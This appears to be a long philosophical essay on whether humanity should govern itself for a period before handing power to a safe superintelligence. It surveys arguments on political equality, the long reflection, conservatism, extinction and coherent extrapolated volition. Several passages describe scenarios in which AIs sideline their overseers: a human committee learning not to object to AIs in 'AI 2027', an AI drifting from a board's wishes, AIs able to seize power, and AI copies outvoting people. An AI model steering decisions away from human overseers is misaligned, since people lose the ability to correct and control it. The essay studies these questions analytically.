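Someone could also argue that a superior doesn't need an inner life. A governing AI would grant some requests and refuse others, and people would learn how to approach it and what it was likely to allow, much as courtiers learn about a king. People don't have to deal with a drought this way. On this view, it is bad to live at the discretion of any agent, whether or not the agent feels anything. That goes further than Kolodny does. It also seems to imply that any software that approves loans is a superior in a small way, unless the complaint applies only to agents with power over nearly everything.

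Christiano's argument applies in part to government by an AI. An AI might have no interests of its own to bias it, and it might understand people's circumstances better than they do. It would also set aside everyone's judgment equally, so nobody could take this as a sign that they ranked below their neighbours. But Christiano also requires that people can see they are being treated equally. If they couldn't follow the AI's reasoning, they would have to take its fairness on trust.

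John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) addresses this problem directly. "Algocracy" is his term for government in which computer algorithms organise and constrain what people do. He builds on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, which is that even if some people know best, others can reasonably reject the idea that this entitles the experts to rule. Danaher thinks public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in and understand the procedures that produce them. Algorithms may make better decisions while leaving people less able to do either. He considers several remedies, including human reviewers and technology that improves people's understanding, but doubts they would be enough.

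Danaher's argument doesn't depend on there being a superior, so it applies to an AI ruler without adjustment. Bostrom pointed out to Kulveit that AI could explain the world better than anyone does now, so a superintelligence might remove much of the difficulty about understanding. But an explanation wouldn't give people a part in the decision. Danaher's supporters would then have to say why taking part matters when people already understand and agree with the decision. Arneson would say that taking part doesn't matter in that case.

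Stilz's argument doesn't depend on people having a superior either, because her complaint is that they did not make the institutions they live under. If a few laboratories installed a superintelligence as ruler, it would be as foreign to most of humanity as an empire is to its subjects. But if people spent years debating its constitution, adopted it by vote and could amend it later, they could regard it as their own, as citizens may regard a supreme court whose judges they didn't choose. Stilz's argument is therefore a strong objection to some ways in which an AI might come to power, but a much weaker one to an AI that people have chosen and continue to endorse.

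### The case for handing over

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), by the pseudonymous utilitarian Bentham's Bulldog, gives the fullest case that people should want such a ruler. It argues that people should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think carefully about ethics and revise their values in response to good arguments. In the paper's view, these AIs could be more virtuous than people because their makers can aim at virtue, which evolution did not. They would also be more intelligent, and fast enough to deal with a crisis that developed too quickly for human deliberation.

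Bentham's Bulldog, like MacAskill, is mainly concerned that people today are probably making serious moral errors. Most people, for example, have never considered whether the suffering of wild animals matters. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future people don't deliberately steer by any moral view would have less than a tenth of the value of one that follows a compromise among reasonable views, and that the compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of a future that follows the correct view.

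People could stay in charge and have AIs advise them. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they would ignore the best advice, because people seldom act on moral conclusions they find strange or inconvenient. Many people who decide that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. Magnus Carlsen would play worse chess if an amateur could veto his moves, and a human veto over a wiser AI would do similar damage.

Chess players, however, all have the same aim, while voters choose aims as well as means, and a veto is one way for them to keep their own aims. Bentham's Bulldog would reply that the AIs will be better at choosing aims too. If there are moral facts, this is a serious reply, because a society can be wrong about its aims just as a player can be wrong about a move. If there are no moral facts, Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to find a compromise among the views that people would hold after ideal reflection,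 but it is then much less clear why this hypothetical compromise should override what people actually decide.

Bentham's Bulldog also sets demanding conditions for a handoff. People should have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, and the AIs should have stable preferences, show great skill at philosophy and prove themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company. The essay focuses on whether to hand over rather than when, though the author worries that efforts to prevent an early handoff might prevent it altogether. The proposal includes a period of human government, since people would have to govern themselves until the conditions were met, but the author values that period only as preparation.

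The essay offers three replies to the objection that a handoff would disenfranchise people. The most direct is that democratic participation may have only instrumental value. Citizens already leave most decisions to representatives, children can't vote, and nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in how to treat it. These examples don't support the reply very well, because voters can dismiss their representatives, children grow up, and a cancer treatment serves an aim that patients already share. None of this would be true of adults who had permanently given up their government. Arneson's claim that nobody has a basic right to power over others is a better argument for the same conclusion.

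Bentham's Bulldog also argues that human rule might disenfranchise far more beings than AI rule would. Digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers, might one day outnumber people by roughly a quadrillion to one, and people could easily ignore their interests. The figure comes from Bostrom, and the essay warns against taking it literally. One way to hand over power would therefore be to give AIs political rights and let them outvote people.

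If AIs voted as equals with humans and outvoted them, Kolodny's argument would give people little reason to object, since losing a vote among equals doesn't make anyone a subordinate. Christiano's would give them more, because he worries about minorities that lose every time, and humans would probably be one. There is also a practical problem if a mind can copy itself, because whoever controls the copying can decide the election by adding voters.

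But this reply has almost no force against a period before advanced AI. The digital minds it is meant to protect don't exist yet, so waiting doesn't disenfranchise them. Someone might regret that they come into existence later, or that fewer of them do, but that is Bostrom's astronomical waste argument, which isn't about voting rights.

The last reply is to divide territory. People would keep full control of the solar system, and AIs would decide what to do with the rest of the universe, about which most people have no strong wishes. This would give a defender of self-government much of what they want. They might still object that people would control the solar system only with the permission of far more powerful AIs, like subjects of an empire that happened not to interfere. How much this matters depends on whether an AI can be a superior in the way a human ruler can.

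Bentham's Bulldog adds that the stakes would outweigh disenfranchisement even if it were a real wrong. It would be worth taking away one person's vote to prevent a war that wiped out a continent, and most defenders of democracy could agree with that. The comparison changes when people can build the same superintelligence a century later, because nearly all of the benefit is then still to come and the only losses are those caused by the delay.

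### Why the period would end

If self-government is good in itself, it is presumably as good in the last year before a handoff as in the first. People would then have a reason to keep it permanently, but no particular reason to end it after two centuries. The same difficulty arose in Bostrom's model without safety progress, where a bonus large enough to justify one year of waiting also justified waiting forever. The arguments of Christiano, Kolodny and Stilz don't resolve this, because none of them implies that self-government stops being valuable at some point, such as when people are ready to give it up.

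A defender can answer that self-government is one good among several. If Alexander is right about Plan A, growing dangers such as engineered pandemics eventually outweigh the benefits of waiting. People would then have reason to hand over government to AI, although they would lose something valuable. The value of self-government could justify a longer wait, but it would not show that a century, or any other length, was right, because the date would depend mostly on those dangers and other considerations.

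A self-governing people might also vote to hand power to AI immediately, and it would be strange to stop them in the name of self-government. John Stuart Mill discussed a similar problem in *On Liberty* (1859), that of people who sell themselves into slavery. He argued that the principle of freedom can't require that a person be free to give up freedom. Applied to a whole people, this would rule out an irrevocable handoff in a hundred years as much as it would now. A revocable handoff doesn't raise Mill's problem in the same way, because later voters could take their power back. If a majority wanted one today, a defender of self-government would struggle to explain why they should have to wait.

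A vote on handing control to AIs might never take place. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that gives only its author's views, describes companies whose AIs do nearly everything better without human help. Owners and managers who insisted on staying involved would slow their companies down, so competition would push them to let the AIs take over. People could lose control of the economy this way, and increasingly of politics, without anyone having proposed it. Unlike people who voted for a handoff and could reverse it, they would have the complaint that Stilz attributes to colonial subjects.

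### Trust, decisions and handing back

What people lose also depends on what they hand over. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they rely on AIs not to seize power, even though the AIs could. They hand over decisions when AIs settle the important questions in practice, even if a human still signs the orders.

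Kokotajlo compares the second arrangement to a child king who lets a grand vizier run the kingdom. The king's commands are binding, but someone trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier's mind. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by his group, a human committee formally supervises an army of superintelligences. The AIs negotiate a treaty with their Chinese counterpart, and the committee approves it. Its members have learned that objecting wastes time, because whenever they objected in the past, the AIs patiently explained why the objection was wrong.

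Someone who values self-government could care about both kinds of handoff, for different reasons. If people hand over trust but keep the decisions, they still govern themselves, though AIs powerful enough to overthrow them could turn on them at any time. People who think it bad to live at another agent's discretion would object to this. If people hand over decisions but not trust, they are like a child king whose vizier can't stage a coup. They can take back power whenever they like, but until they do, they hardly determine what happens. Kokotajlo finds this arrangement hard to imagine with superhuman AIs, because it would require extreme vigilance in controlling them.

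Several readers doubted that the categories were clear enough. One pointed out that a country's workers could expropriate its shareholders if they all acted together, yet nobody would ordinarily say the shareholders had handed over trust. Another proposed adding "epistemic handoff", in which a president makes every decision but relies on an AI's briefings and analysis. By that standard, the voters and politicians of Plan A might have handed over much well before 2040.

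Kokotajlo expects leaders to trust AIs too early but hand over decisions to them too late, so that humans stay involved when they mostly get in the way. Here he is judging human involvement by its results. He also gives a reason for humans to keep making decisions even when the AIs are completely trustworthy. A charity's chief executive might never lie and always obey the board, but have a different attitude to risk and gradually take the charity somewhere the board didn't want to go. This is also a concern about results, although the board is the one judging them.

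If people kept enough authority after a handoff, they would have little need for a human-governed period first. In Plan A, AIs control the nuclear missiles after 2040 while people go on making policy. If that is real self-government, people can have it along with the medical benefits of superintelligence, and the years before the handoff add only the chance to govern without AIs controlling the missiles. A defender of the period must therefore argue that governing under this arrangement isn't real self-government, or that people's authority would gradually become a formality.

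The post *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AIs might one day return decisions to people because they conclude that the handoff lacked broad enough consent, finish a limited task such as ending an emergency, or find that they can't make themselves trustworthy at the next level of capability. People should therefore keep their own institutions intact. A commenter replied that institutions can formally survive after the people in them have forgotten how to govern. Reviewing an AI's plan uses different skills from devising and carrying out one, and officials could sound competent for years after losing those skills. If the AIs governed well, no failure would reveal the loss, and keeping people in practice would look like a waste of money.

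This is a plausible account of how people could gradually lose authority, but a long period of human government beforehand would do little to prevent it. The experienced officials would eventually die, and their successors would never have governed without AI. To prevent that, people would have to keep governing something themselves after the handoff. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that an early handoff be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention, and that process would need competent people to run it.

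### What enforcing the wait would do

During a long human-governed period, somebody would also have to stop the people who didn't want to wait. *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) argues that this would require something close to a world government. Ordinary choices tend to move in the same direction across many people and places, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require far more intrusive powers than preventing nuclear war or pandemics.

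Hanson also thinks the arrangement might never end. People would grow used to a static world of moral debate, and many would come to consider it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal.

Ord replies that only radical technologies and choices would have to wait, which answers much of this. Farming, medicine and family life could change as they always have. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he adds that people could adopt even a radical technology once they had found a safer version, or were sure that its risk was low or unavoidable. Such a society would change far more than the frozen one Hanson describes.

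The need for worldwide control is harder to answer. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that he hoped to manage with the bare minimum of binding international rules. But even a ban on superintelligence alone would have to hold everywhere for centuries, and as Alexander observed about Plan A, enforcement gets harder as chips and algorithms improve. Ord also wants humanity to achieve safety before the long reflection. Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that removing the danger of nuclear war might take a global government or a single dominant power, and that creating one is the kind of momentous decision the long reflection is supposed to postpone.

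Enforcement could also damage self-government itself. If a dominant power forbids everyone else to build superintelligence, however wisely, it has become the benevolent empire. Countries that agree to limits by treaty are still governing themselves, but treaties need renewal, and a generation that no longer agreed with the ban would have to be free to leave. The human-governed period might not last very long if this freedom were respected, and denying it would subject many people to rule by other people in order to protect them from rule by AI.

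In another objection that Hanson quotes, Stocker asks why humanity would ever want to stop if it could spend 10,000 years on a shared philosophical project. Someone who thinks the project is good in itself could reply that wanting to continue is reasonable, but they would then be defending permanent human government.

### Calls for human control in 2026

The leaders of OpenAI have come close to defending the view that self-government is good apart from its results. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

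Altman and Brockman would apply these limits even to a perfectly aligned AI, because they think something far beyond people's understanding may also be beyond their control. Someone who wanted control only as protection against AIs with bad goals would have much less use for it once the goals were perfect, so they seem to value control for its own sake. They also treat it as a safeguard, since they would make the first limit depend on whether people can monitor what the models are doing.

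Altman's other remarks also mix practical reasons for human control with reasons for valuing it in itself. "I don't want to be a Labrador," he said, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A Labrador with a good owner has food, affection and medical care, so Altman must be objecting to something other than bad treatment. In an earlier OpenAI article, which the blogger Reece (2026) quoted in June, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued against automating everything because it would be "unfulfilling" and "dangerous". The danger is a reason to keep human control as a safeguard, while the lack of fulfilment is closer to a reason for valuing control itself. But "unfulfilling" could also mean just that people would be less happy.

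None of this is an argument for a temporary period of human government. Altman thinks people should "always" be in control, as ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reported in early November, and OpenAI intends to keep building smarter AI. It is also unclear which people he means. The November essay leaves it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay relies on standards agreed among companies, gives governments no specific role and leaves open who would check compliance. If a handful of companies set the limits, humans would be in control, but most people would have no more say than the empire's subjects.

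Pope Leo XIV gave a different kind of reason when he addressed AI scientists on 30 October 2026. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, he told them that "certain decisions must never be delegated" and named those that affect human life, freedom and the use of force. Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* reported that he also asked for ways to examine and challenge decisions about AI and to compensate people whom it harms. Those procedures are safeguards, but the ban on delegation is more than a safeguard because Leo doesn't make it conditional on machines making worse decisions than people.

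Leo XIV's reason, given in *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, is that AI systems have no moral conscience and can't bear responsibility for consequences. A machine that sentenced someone to prison, even correctly, couldn't answer for the sentence. On this view, human judgment is morally necessary in such cases whatever the results, which makes it closer to an end than a safeguard. But this view requires only that a responsible human decide, and a conscientious official of the benevolent empire would meet that requirement.

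## Whether more years of the human era are worth having for their own sake

People can want the human era to last longer without having a theory about who has a right to govern. They may love their parliaments and universities as they love an old building, or feel that humanity ought to finish what it has started. Philosophers have defended both attitudes, mostly in work on conservation or human extinction. A safe superintelligence would not kill anyone, so these arguments count against a handoff only if they concern more than the survival of the species. They must also show that extra years of the human era would be better, which is harder than showing that the era is good.

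### Keeping what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when people could replace them with better ones. Suppose a museum could get a slightly better statue only by melting down a fine one it already owns. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes a passage saying that anyone who happily agrees to this is treating the old statue as a mere container for beauty. Cohen thinks people should care about the statue itself as well as how much beauty the world contains.

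The bias is limited. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses it as an extra amount added to the existing thing's ordinary value. If a parliament is worth 100 and the bias adds 20, people should refuse a replacement worth 110 and accept one worth 130. Bader points out that it is unclear how to calculate this extra amount. Unless it is very large, the benefits of a superintelligence that cured ageing and prevented wars would easily exceed it.

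An AI could take over and leave every human institution standing. Parliament might still meet and pass a budget that the AI had drafted. But a conservative of this kind wants to preserve more than an institution's name and building. Nebel imagines All Souls College, Oxford, one of Cohen's favourite examples, hosting children's birthday parties and becoming a Christian rock record label. The college would still exist, but its admirers would think they had lost it. If a parliament is valuable because its members settle the country's disputes, reducing it to approving an AI's decisions would be a similar loss. The argument therefore gives people some reason to stay in charge.

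It gives them the same reason at every date, however. Melting the statue next century would be as great a loss as melting it today, and postponing the loss doesn't avoid it. Bader notes that the bias covers both things that already exist and things that will exist whatever anyone chooses. If superintelligence is certain to replace human government eventually, both have the extra value, so neither has an advantage. In a footnote, Bader says it is unclear what Cohen would think when the replacement is certain and only its date is open. Cherishing the old thing might mean delaying its end, or respect for the new thing might require indifference about the timing. Someone choosing between a safe superintelligence now and the same one in a century faces this case.

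*Conservatism Reconsidered* (O'Brien, 2021) gives an example that separates the badness of destruction from the benefit of lasting longer. It compares a history in which a valuable object has always existed and ceases to exist at a certain moment with one in which the object comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, explains that time in this case has no beginning or end, so the object exists for equally long in both histories. Someone who prefers the history without the destruction shares the conservative attitude. Quigley doubts that this preference explains much of ordinary conservatism, since a person who thought the histories equally good would hardly seem mad. The preference is also about whether a thing ends, so it gives no reason to want an extra century of the human era before an ending that is coming anyway.

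Once an AI government exists, it too is an existing valuable thing, so the bias favours keeping it. Quigley reports that Cohen accepted that his principle favours a newly created thing over restoring an old one, and that he regarded this as a shortcoming. A critic might suspect plain status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord designed their reversal test to detect. Bader asks whether a bias for existing good things should come with a bias against existing bad ones. If so, the two biases might largely cancel out, because human government includes conscription and corruption as well as parliaments.

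Some valuable things aren't worth keeping forever. Nebel mentions sandcastles and chalk drawings on pavements, whose disappearance may be part of what they are. A period of human government could be like this if people had planned it as preparation for AI, just as a caretaker government is meant to serve only until its successor takes over. But hardly anyone who founded a parliament thought of it as a temporary arrangement until AI was ready.

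The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks the reason to preserve something comes from the people who value it. On his view, as Nebel summarises it, valuing something involves attachment, and people can be attached only to what they are acquainted with. They can therefore be attached to the governments they have but not to an AI government that doesn't exist yet. Quigley adds that breaking attachments is painful, and that people who are always looking for something better miss the contentment of accepting what they have. An extreme case would be someone who was ready to exchange their spouse for a slightly better one.

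Quigley also thinks that the wish to restore a lost thing fades gradually. Attachment to human institutions is a better reason to make a handoff gradual than to make it late. A wait of about a lifetime would spare people alive today from watching the institutions they love give way, but children who grow up during the wait will become attached to the same institutions, and in seventy years they will have as much reason to object as their grandparents did. The first generation to grow up under AI government would have less reason to object.

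### Whether the date of the end matters

Humanity will die out eventually, whatever anyone does, and *On becoming extinct* (Lenman, 2002) argues that from an impersonal perspective it doesn't matter when. Some generation has to be the last, and delaying extinction by a thousand years only changes which one. A person can be glad that jazz existed without thinking that three centuries of it would make the history of the universe better than two would.

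Lenman doesn't think people are foolish to care about their successors, but he thinks their reasons are local and personal and come from a "generation-centered perspective" (quoted in Cholbi). Handfield similarly concludes that the main reasons for prolonging the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons will probably end up favouring an earlier extinction.

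The same reasoning applies to human government, which must also end, either in a handoff to AI or with the extinction of the species. Anyone persuaded by Lenman has no impersonal reason to want another century of it. But the timing of an inevitable end can still matter. Everyone dies, but it matters a great deal whether they die at twenty or at eighty. So Lenman must also claim that humanity is unlike a person, who usually benefits from more life. Utilitarians reject his conclusion because more years contain more happy lives.

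In 2017 the philosopher Johann Frick gave a different reason for caring about the date. He holds that humanity has final value, and that the right response is to sustain humanity into the future. His view doesn't depend on the utilitarian idea that adding happy people makes the world better. Someone who values the Welsh language wants it to go on having speakers, but need not want as many speakers as possible. They would also think that letting Welsh lapse because all languages die in the end is a failure to value it properly.

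Whether this is a reason to delay a handoff depends on what "humanity" means. Finneron-Burns (2024), in *‘Humanity’*, observes that most people, when pressed, don't think it means simply all living human beings. They seem to mean something like a corporation, which exists independently of its members. She notes that Frick raises the question at the end of his paper but gives no positive answer. If humanity is the species, a safe superintelligence would protect it, and Frick's argument favours building one soon. If humanity is a community that directs its own affairs, a handoff might end it even if everybody survived. A defender of human government has to argue for this second meaning, since Frick's argument doesn't supply it.

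Scheffler's argument about extinction starts from what he calls the infertility scenario. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* illustrates it with P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody in the scenario will die early, but Scheffler still expects people to lose much of their ability to care about anything. He infers that humanity's survival matters more to people, in one respect, than their own survival.

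On this account, people are attached to a culture and way of life as well as a species. Knutzen (2023) points out in *Unfinished Business* that this attachment would be satisfied if the culture stayed the same for ever. We can imagine a similar case for a handoff, in which children are born and choirs still sing, but an AI makes every significant decision. Most people would presumably go on caring about their families and their music. A medical researcher might lose heart, as they would in the infertile world, because the AI will find the cure first and their work no longer leads to anything. Scheffler's argument therefore gives much stronger reason to preserve culture than to preserve human control, except where people's activities matter to them because somebody needs the results.

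Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects to all views that add a special value of humanity to the welfare of future people. The two will eventually conflict, and Fanciullo thinks such views have no plausible way to decide between them. Delaying a safe superintelligence creates this conflict immediately. Someone who gives weight to humanity's control of its affairs has to say how many deaths that the superintelligence could have prevented a decade of that control is worth. Governments choose between opera houses and hospitals without an exact rate of exchange, so the conflict doesn't prove that the special value is imaginary. But merely asserting the value isn't enough to justify a long delay.

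### Solving problems oneself

Solving a difficult problem oneself seems to have some worth beyond that of having the answer. People who do crosswords, for example, don't want the solutions printed in the squares. A medical researcher who loses heart when an AI takes over the work is responding to the loss of this good. Someone might likewise think that knowing the laws of nature would be worth less if a stronger mind wrote them down for us than if we discovered them ourselves.

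In the essay "Amputation of Destiny" (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, discusses Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which enormously intelligent machines called Minds run a society whose human citizens want for nothing. Yudkowsky objects that these humans are no longer the main characters of their own story, because the Minds make the choices that matter. Part of his answer is to avoid making the first superintelligence a person, so that it doesn't take over the leading role. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who opposes building superintelligence on the present path, makes a similar complaint in "The choice before us", from *Keep the Future Human*. He predicts that even in the best outcome machines would plan, decide and create for people, who would become "spoiled children".

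The plainest objection to delaying superintelligence so that humans can make discoveries themselves is that some people urgently need those discoveries. Suppose a scientist learns that a colleague has found a cure for a fatal disease, and asks her to hide it for ten years so that he can have the satisfaction of finding it himself. Nobody would think his achievement worth the patients' lives. The argument for delay is much better for problems whose answers can wait, such as the early history of the universe, but delaying superintelligence would delay the cures too.

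If the AI held back, people could get the cures at once and still have some problems to solve themselves. Yudkowsky explored this in "Free to Optimize" (2009). An AI that stepped in to fix each difficulty would leave people little chance to shape their own lives. It might instead improve the background rules of their lives, which they could learn and plan around as they do with a predictable legal system, and leave them to build careers and settle quarrels by their own efforts. If this worked, much of the value of achievement would survive the handoff to AI, and there would be less reason to delay it.

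If an advanced AI deliberately left some problems for people to solve, their achievement in solving them would still lack something, though it isn't obvious how much this matters. Newton's achievement in discovering calculus is no smaller if a distant civilisation discovered it a million years ago. But Newton couldn't have asked that civilisation for the answer, whereas people could ask the AI. They could still take pride in solving the problem, as a mountaineer can in climbing a mountain that has a cable car. Solving a problem when nobody knows whether it can be solved is another kind of achievement, and the years before superintelligence may be the last in which people can do it.

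Knutzen argues that this good is shared by more people than the few who make great discoveries, and compares science to a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes. The early runners win along with the rest of the team, although they die before the finish. On this view, the farmers and teachers who support the scientists also share in the result.

Knutzen's paper is about extinction and doesn't discuss what happens if people hand projects such as science over to an advanced AI. One could say that humanity would then have stopped pursuing those projects itself, though building the AI would also be a considerable achievement. Knutzen values science largely because understanding nature is good. If people come to understand nature with an AI's help, they still have that good, and the only loss is that they didn't reach it unaided.

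Knutzen considers a chain of people holding lights that forms a beautiful pattern from space. The worry is that forming it would be pointless if nobody could ever see it and the people got nothing from taking part. This worry also applies to this remainder, because "humanity did this without help" could be a similar pattern. It seems worth creating only if people care about taking part in it, and then its value depends on how much they care.

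Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* imagines a far wider gap between the helper and the helped. Ants have somehow made humans serve them, and the humans write memoirs. In the first, they contentedly spear anteaters and build bridges, but they never develop science and can do nothing when the ants begin to die of disease. In another, they breed anteaters for the pleasure of killing them, and the ants cannot understand what an anteater farm is. Humans who may do only what ants would recognise can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they can't use an antifungal drug. Later servants fill planets with laboratories to protect the ants. They treat the Ant Hill as sacred and never alter it, so the ants live as they always have and never learn what a planet is. In the last memoir, a council of humans argues about what ants would want if they understood physics.

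The chapter is about how hard it would be to instruct a mind far more capable than one's own. Conitzer expects readers to regret that the humans in the first memoir never develop their abilities, and does not argue for or against the idea that free development is valuable in itself. But those humans are satisfied with their work, so readers who feel sorry for them must think the humans lack something other than contentment.

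People after a handoff, however, are in the position of the ants, which don't seem to lose any achievement when humans fight the fungus for them, since they would never have found a drug themselves. The argument for leaving problems to people therefore assumes that people, unlike ants, would solve many of them given time. Conitzer thinks people plausibly still have a great deal to learn through language and culture, but sees no reason to be confident that everything important is within their reach. If a problem is beyond them, waiting would deprive them of the answer without giving them any achievement.

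### How the value might depend on the length

Even if years of human government are valuable for their own sake, the best length for the period depends on how that value accumulates. Suppose people wait T years and lose 2 units of value each year, a simple stand-in for the deaths and lost benefits in Bostrom's models.

The simplest possibility is that each year adds a fixed amount of value. At 3 units a year, a period of T years adds 3T and the delay loses 2T, so the net value is T, and a longer wait is always better. At 1 unit a year, the net value is −T, and people should hand over at once. As in Bostrom's model without safety progress, no fixed amount makes a wait of one or two centuries the best choice.

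The value might instead level off. Suppose the period could be worth at most 400 units, and people gain half of the remaining value every 35 years. A wait of 35 years is then worth 200 units, and a wait of 70 years is worth 300. The first year adds about 8 units, the 35th about 4, and the 70th about 2. At that point another year adds no more than is lost by waiting, so the best wait is about 70 years. Doubling the maximum to 800 units lengthens the best wait by only 35 years.

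The value might instead depend on reaching a threshold at which humanity's history under its own government counts as complete. Suppose reaching it takes 150 years and is worth 400 units, while stopping earlier is worth nothing. Waiting 150 years loses 300 units, so the net gain is 100. Stopping after 149 years would be worse than any other choice except waiting far too long.

The table shows the value of each wait after subtracting its cost.

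| Years of waiting | Fixed amount (3 a year) | Levels off (400 at most) | Threshold (400 after 150 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 151 | −100 |
| 70 | 70 | 160 | −140 |
| 100 | 100 | 145 | −200 |
| 150 | 150 | 79 | 100 |
| 200 | 200 | −8 | 0 |
| Best wait | No end | About 70 years | 150 years |

If the value of a period of human government levels off over time, or depends on reaching a threshold, the period could be worth having and still worth ending. The arguments about political equality could not explain this. The two views give different results when the yearly loss from waiting changes. If waiting lost 3 units a year, the best wait under levelling off would shorten to about 50 years. Under the threshold, the whole wait would lose 450 units, and it would be better not to start. But people who had already waited 50 years would lose only 300 more units by finishing,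 so they should carry on. Humanity has governed itself for thousands of years, so someone who believes in a threshold can say that most of the loss is already in the past.

Knutzen comes closest to giving reasons for favouring one account of how value grows with extra years. Some goods, such as art and happiness, can continue without limit, so they fit a model in which each year adds the same value. Others belong to projects with a goal, and their value has a natural end point. Since Knutzen values both completing such projects and making progress on them, they could fit either a threshold or a curve that levels off. Great discoveries also suggest levelling off, if people tend to make the easier ones first. On Lenman's view, extra years add nothing, so it is best not to delay the handoff. The same is true if the only loss is the one Cohen describes and the handoff brings it about no matter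 when it happens.

A threshold needs a goal, and a suitable one is hard to name. Knutzen's main example is the systematic understanding of nature, but nobody knows how far human minds can take it. If the goal is out of reach, people would wait for ever and bear the harms of delay every year. A worldwide end to war would be easier to recognise, but Knutzen thinks goals of justice give no reason to continue the human story, only a reason to make it just if it does continue. After a safe handoff the story would continue anyway, and the AI might end war within a year. A defender of waiting would have to believe that achieving the same peace without AI is enough of an improvement to justify the wars in between.

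### Replacement by children and replacement by AI

All these arguments depend on the idea that the people of later centuries will continue something that belongs to people today. Barnett's comparison with generational change gives a reason to doubt this. Everyone now in charge will die, and people with somewhat different values will take over. He calls the people alive today "shumanity" and uses "humanity" for everyone who will ever live. Old age will wipe out shumanity and its peculiar values within about a century, yet nobody treats this as the end of the world. Barnett thinks it isn't obvious that replacement by AIs would be much worse. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he considers three moral views and finds a long delay to AI clearly beneficial on only one, which is not the standard utilitarian view.

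If the superintelligence is safe, the comparison has to be about who is in control. Over two centuries of waiting, control would pass through about seven generations. The people who finally decided on the handoff might differ from people today as much as people today differ from those of the 1820s. If someone wants a long human era in order to preserve their own values, a superintelligence that followed this year's instructions would do that far better.

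Barnett's critics expect descendants to share far more of people's values than an AI would. One of them adds that every generation struggles to pass on its values, and that partial failure is no reason to accept total defeat. This is a fair objection to a dangerous AI, but it has much less force against a safe one, which by assumption does what people intend. Values also drift further from one generation to the next over the centuries, and an AI trained on today's writings might be closer to today's readers than people in 2500 would be.

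Another reply is that how values change matters more than whether they stay the same. Children quarrel with their parents, live with the consequences of their own ideas and sometimes change their minds. A society that gives up a cruel custom this way has made the improvement itself. Someone who values this process can welcome descendants who disagree with them and still object to a superintelligence that locks in today's opinions. But this is an objection to freezing values, and a superintelligence could leave people free to keep changing theirs, with its instructions revised to match.

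Barnett also compares concern for the human species to nationalism that puts the nation above its people. A defender can answer that valuing a group needn't mean sacrificing its members. An orchestra can replace all its players over fifty years and remain the same orchestra, and a listener can value that continuity without wishing any player harm. The same listener might think that a recording, even a better-sounding one, is no substitute. The comparison with nationalism is fairer when people die for the sake of the group, as everyone whom a superintelligence could have saved would do if it were long delayed.

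Finally, generations take turns governing. Parents hand over their offices, and their children can repeal their laws and must later make room for others. An AI government that nobody could remove would end this. That is a real difference between children and a permanent AI ruler. But like Mill's argument about slavery, this difference counts against an irrevocable handoff at any date, and waiting a century first would give only three or four more generations a turn.

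## Whether computing the outcome could replace living through it

A safe superintelligence might be able to work out what people would decide after two centuries of governing themselves and carry out those decisions this year, so that nobody died waiting for them. If it could do this reliably, people would not need to live through the human-governed period for the sake of its results. Similarly, if a psychologist who knew the jurors extremely well could correctly tell the court at the start of a four-day deliberation that they would acquit, the judge could free the defendant at once.

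### What the AI would work out

Two proposals describe such a calculation, though both were answers to the separate question of what goal to give a superintelligence. Programmers who wrote their own moral principles into it might make their errors permanent, as Aristotle might have done with his views on slavery. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI instead work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that.

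In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. It is harder if Fred is a hunter-gatherer and somebody asks him how to program an AI. He would need years of education before he had a view, and today's Fred might not recognise the man who finally gave it. Yudkowsky describes such cases by their distance from the present person. At a short distance, people would accept the conclusion as soon as somebody explained it. At a medium distance, they would accept it only after long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

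To find humanity's volition, the AI imagines people changed in several ways:

- They know more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was.
- They think faster or better. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might find a simpler way after another week's thought.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The AI would leave the murder out of his volition.
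- They have grown up further together. The AI models how people would argue with and influence one another, not what each would conclude alone in a padded cell.

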